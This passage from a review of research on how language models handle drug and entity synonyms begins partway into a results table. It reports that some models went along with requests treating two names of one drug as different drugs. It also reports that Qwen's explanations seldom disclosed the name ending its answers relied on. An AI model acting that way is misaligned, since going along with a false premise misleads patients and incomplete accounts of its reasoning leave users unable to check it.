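| Phi-3-medium | 65.44% | 56.89% | 8.55 | 21% |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.25% | 54.44% | 6.82 | 19% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.02% | 53.95% | 6.08 | 17% |
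| Mistral-7B | 55.03% | 48.48% | 6.55 | 22% |

The table doesn't support Gallifant and colleagues' conclusion that larger open models are more sensitive to the swap. Llama-3-70B lost slightly more points than Llama-3-8B, but the larger Qwen and Mistral models lost fewer than the smaller ones. All three larger models lost a smaller share of the points they could have lost.

The scores of company-hosted models need some caution, because their ranking suggests a fault in how the test scored some of them. GPT-3.5 scored 97.29% with generic names, well above GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro by almost 10 points. Gemini 1 Pro also scored 4 points higher with brand names than with generic names.

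For the open models, at least some of the losses are too large to be chance. Llama-3-70B lost a net 40 of the 348 MedMCQA questions. McNemar's test depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong, which the paper does not report. But even if all 348 had changed, the test statistic would be 40² / 348, or 4.6, above the significance threshold of 3.84. On MedQA the same model lost a net nine questions, which would be significant only if at most 21 answers had changed.

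### Did the models remember the exam?

Gallifant and colleagues suspect the models had memorised the questions. They searched Dolma, an open collection of training text with 3.1 trillion tokens (words and parts of words), for eight-token sequences from the two exams. By their count, 99.21% of the MedQA test questions and 34.13% of those in MedMCQA were contaminated.

The models lost an average of 2.4 points on MedQA and 5.4 on MedMCQA. If memorised wording caused the losses, they should have lost more on MedQA, because nearly every MedQA question was in the training text. Gallifant and colleagues think contamination explains the difference. That could be true if a model remembers a MedQA question so well that it recalls the answer despite the new drug name. In that case, memory hid the models' trouble with brand names on MedQA but did not cause the larger losses on MedMCQA.

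They also tested an OLMo model trained only on Dolma. It lost 3 points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA. Its MedQA score was only 31.22%, though, so it could hardly answer those questions in any wording, and its score had little room to fall.

Three fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 that ranked high on a medical leaderboard look less suspicious after the correction for guessing. One raised the 8B model's accuracy from 60% to 85%, but its accuracy fell to 70% with brand names, a loss of 15 points, compared with about 7 for the original model. After the correction, the losses are much closer, at 25% and about 20%.

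Rare names are another possible cause. In Dolma, the median generic name on the researchers' list appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. These counts were made before a physician chose one brand per drug, so the brands in the test may be more common. The larger models could still match brand names to generic ones in a multiple-choice quiz with over 97% accuracy. But picking the right match from a few options is easier than recalling it during a clinical case, so a model can pass the quiz and still have trouble with the brand name in a case.

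*When helpfulness backfires*, a later study, used the RABBITS pairs and found that models that could match the two names of a drug still complied with requests that treated them as different drugs. This is more a failure to object to a bad request than a failure to understand synonyms, but it shows that a model can pass a quiz on drug names and still not use that knowledge.

### Predicting interactions under another name

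*ColdDDI*, a benchmark by Liang, Wu and colleagues (October 2026), separates a drug's name from other information about it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, to predict whether two drugs interact. They then tested it on pairs in which neither drug had appeared in the interaction training data, so it could not have memorised their interactions during fine-tuning.

One version of the model received only the two drug names. Another also received facts from DrugBank, a drug database, such as which enzymes break each drug down and which proteins it acts on. To test whether the model had memorised names, the researchers replaced both names with DrugBank synonyms, making up to three variants per pair, and left the facts unchanged.

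Seven filters decided which synonyms qualified. A synonym had to:

1. be readable as English
2. have between 4 and 60 characters
3. contain only unaccented letters, digits, spaces and hyphens
4. differ from the standard name in more than capital letters
5. share fewer than 60% of its two-letter sequences with the standard name
6. not begin with a digit or a single letter, which excludes catalogue numbers and abbreviations
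7. contain no trademark or copyright sign

The fifth filter makes the test harder by removing synonyms that are only spelling variants. Of the roughly 3,800 test pairs, it left 556 in which both drugs had a usable synonym. The table again uses AUC, which here measures how well a model ranks interacting pairs above pairs with no recorded interaction, so guessing scores 50.

| Measure | Names only | Names and facts |
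|---|---:|---:|
| Same answer with both sets of names | 73.0% | 84.6% |
| Average change in the probability of "yes" | 22.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Correlation between the two probabilities | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| AUC with standard names | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| AUC with synonyms | 63.8 | 75.3 |

Liang and colleagues fairly conclude that the version with facts does not depend on memorised name strings, but this doesn't mean that the model recognises the synonyms. In a separate experiment on the whole test set, they replaced both names with placeholders, and AUC fell from 77.6 to 75.9. Removing the names therefore lowered AUC about as much as replacing them with synonyms did. The model's answers could stay the same because the facts in the prompt had not changed.

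The first column is the one that tests synonyms. In it, the model changed its answer on 27% of pairs and lost more than a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Its knowledge of a drug was partly tied to one spelling of the name, but some of it carried over, since the model still did better than chance with the synonyms.

Liang and colleagues ran the synonym test on only one model, which has a billion parameters. They did not run it on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reached AUCs of 71.0 and 75.1 on the main task with the facts and without fine-tuning.

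### Reading the class of a drug from its ending

A model can also answer a question about a drug it doesn't know by using clues in the drug's name. Generic names follow international rules, and their endings often indicate the drug's class. For example, names ending in "-cillin" belong to antibiotics related to penicillin. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models rely on such word parts.

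The researchers took 655 drug-name endings, with an example drug for each, from a list by the American Medical Association. From "ampicillin" they made "dimicillin", with an invented beginning and a real ending, and "dimiglimto", which is entirely invented. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, then had to identify each drug from four options: the definition that fits the ending, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In a second task, the models answered questions a patient might ask, such as whether the drug works for a certain condition.

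The models were much more likely to choose the definition that fits the ending for names like "dimicillin" than for names like "dimiglimto". In the multiple-choice task, this effect was stronger in larger models. Some models identified "tablecillin" as a medicine. Meditron3-7B, which had extra medical training, accepted nearly every name, real or invented, in the second task.

To find out what models rely on for real drugs, Mo and colleagues swapped the beginning, the ending or both for invented strings. With p for the probability of the expected answer, the score for the ending is:

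(p with only the ending real − p with both parts invented) / (p with the real name − p with both parts invented)

In a hypothetical example, the probability is 0.90 for "ampicillin", 0.70 for "dimicillin", 0.20 for "ampiglimto" and 0.10 for "dimiglimto". The real name raises the probability by 0.80 over the fully invented one. The real ending alone raises it by 0.60, so the ending scores 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. The real beginning alone raises it by 0.10, so the beginning scores 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125. The whole name scores the remaining 0.125, the share of the increase that appears only when both parts are real. Each drug was sorted by its highest score, or under "no signal" if the model's probabilities for the real name and an invented one barely differed.

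| Main source of the answer | OLMo-3-7B, multiple choice | OLMo-3-7B, patient questions | Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B, patient questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ending | 120 | 80 | 206 | 110 |
| Beginning | 11 | 34 | 9 | 60 |
| Whole name | 115 | 172 | 157 | 187 |
| Mixed | 23 | 33 | 31 | 38 |
| No signal | 384 | 334 | 250 | 258 |

For between 12% and 32% of the 653 drugs, results depended mainly on the name's ending. The largest group in every column is "no signal". For OLMo's multiple-choice answers, this seems to reflect a lack of knowledge, since the model chose the right definition only 24% of the time, no better than guessing. The list has one example per word part, regardless of the drug's popularity, so the shares would probably differ for the medicines people ask about most.

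*When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), by Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, reports that the model relied more on the name's ending when the drug was rarer in its training data. The study found this only in the multiple-choice task, where the correlation was weak (−0.21). For the patient questions, the correlation was not significant (−0.06).

Ai2 points out that a drug name's ending is meant to show the drug's class, so using it isn't wrong in itself. It becomes a problem when a model has no other information about the drug. OLMo, for example, described antazoline, an antihistamine, with the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant that narrows blood vessels. A user would not discover this reliance on the ending by asking the model for its reasons. When Qwen explained its choices for 70 drugs where the choice depended on the ending, it chose the expected definition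 51 times and mentioned the ending in only three of those explanations.

### Why the shortcut breaks under a swap

Brand names usually lack the endings that mark a generic drug's class, such as "-pril" for one class of blood-pressure drugs. A model might know that enalapril lowers blood pressure only from this ending. Replacing "enalapril" with its brand name, Vasotec, preserves the label but removes that clue. The model then fails because it never learned much about enalapril, not because it forgot or misread a synonym.

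This could account for some of the accuracy losses in RABBITS, where nearly every swap went from generic to brand name. A tester could check by scoring the ending of each RABBITS drug name and comparing losses between high and low scores. If the shortcut is the cause, accuracy should fall most for drugs with high scores. Swaps from brand to generic name should also raise accuracy, but the 29 swaps in that direction are too few to show it.

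The same shortcut causes the opposite failure when two drugs share an ending. Replacing "antazoline" with "naphazoline" changes the drug and can change the correct answer, but a model that uses only the "-azoline" ending is likely to give the same answer for both. A drug-name test that contains only brand swaps would miss this failure.

Language models can take the names of traditional Chinese medicines too literally. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models for the ingredients of 220 preparations from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia. The models got most of them wrong. For capsules named after saiga antelope horn, a model trained on Chinese medicine listed only the horn and missed the other nine ingredients. When the name contained no clue to the ingredients, models listed common herbs. Liquorice is in 55 of the 220 preparations, but one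 model listed it for 153.

Li and colleagues also asked the models to confirm or reject a list of ingredients. Half of the lists were correct, and in the others they had replaced half of the ingredients. Four models accepted every list and so scored 50%, and a fifth scored 50.91%. The best, DeepSeek-R1-7B, scored 70.91%. When a program added relevant pharmacopoeia entries to the prompt, one of the four that had accepted every list rose to 82.27%, though it still accepted 39 of the 110 false lists.

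Always answering yes is a bias towards one answer and is unrelated to the name. The evidence that models read names literally comes from the printed examples, which Li and colleagues did not count. A direct test would be to give the same preparation a name that mentions no ingredient and check whether the model still lists the horn.

### Diseases and people with several names

Disease vocabularies also list synonyms under a single code. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization*, models had to turn a medical term into its code in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a catalogue of signs and symptoms. One model trained only on the standard names. Another also trained on half of the catalogue's synonyms. A plain keyword search served as a comparison for two of the tests:

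| Test terms | Trained on standard names | Trained on names and half the synonyms | Keyword search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HPO synonyms | 11.2% | 92.7% | – |
| Synonyms from SNOMED CT, another medical vocabulary | 3.7% | 24.8% | 39.6% |
| Lay terms written by ChatGPT | 4.6% | 23.1% | 26.5% |

Training on synonyms produced the large gain in the first row, but most of that gain vanished when the test synonyms came from another source. On those synonyms, the keyword search did better than either model. The second model had apparently learned the wording of synonyms in this catalogue more than the meaning of the terms. A tester should therefore take some of the test synonyms from a source not used in training.

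Outside medicine, *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test. It is built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative title, such as "NYT", to the right article, "The New York Times". The dataset, RedirectQA, contains questions about 14,672 facts under the standard name and 15,888 alternatives. Only the name changes, so the correct answer stays the same.

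Redirects need filtering too, because a book's title may lead to the article on its author. The researchers kept 33 kinds of redirect that clearly mark another name for the same thing. They also dropped any name that matched the label of another Wikidata entry.

All 13 models gave some answers that were right under one name and wrong under the other. Differences in punctuation, accents or spelling had the least effect. Aliases and abbreviations had more, and initials like "NYT" were among the hardest. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but called Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, an actor. Sometimes the alternative name worked better, as when the same model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, the name he played under.

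In the models whose training data was public, accuracy rose with how often the name in the question appeared in that data, and often also with how often the person or thing appeared under all its names combined. Nishida and colleagues infer that a model does not store facts separately for each name, but that it retrieves them better with some names than with others.

A wrong answer about Jack Back may mean that the model never learned that he is David Guetta, or that it learned this but failed to use it. More training text could fix the first fault but not necessarily the second. Asking the model who Jack Back is, as Gallifant and colleagues asked about their drug pairs, would help distinguish the two faults.
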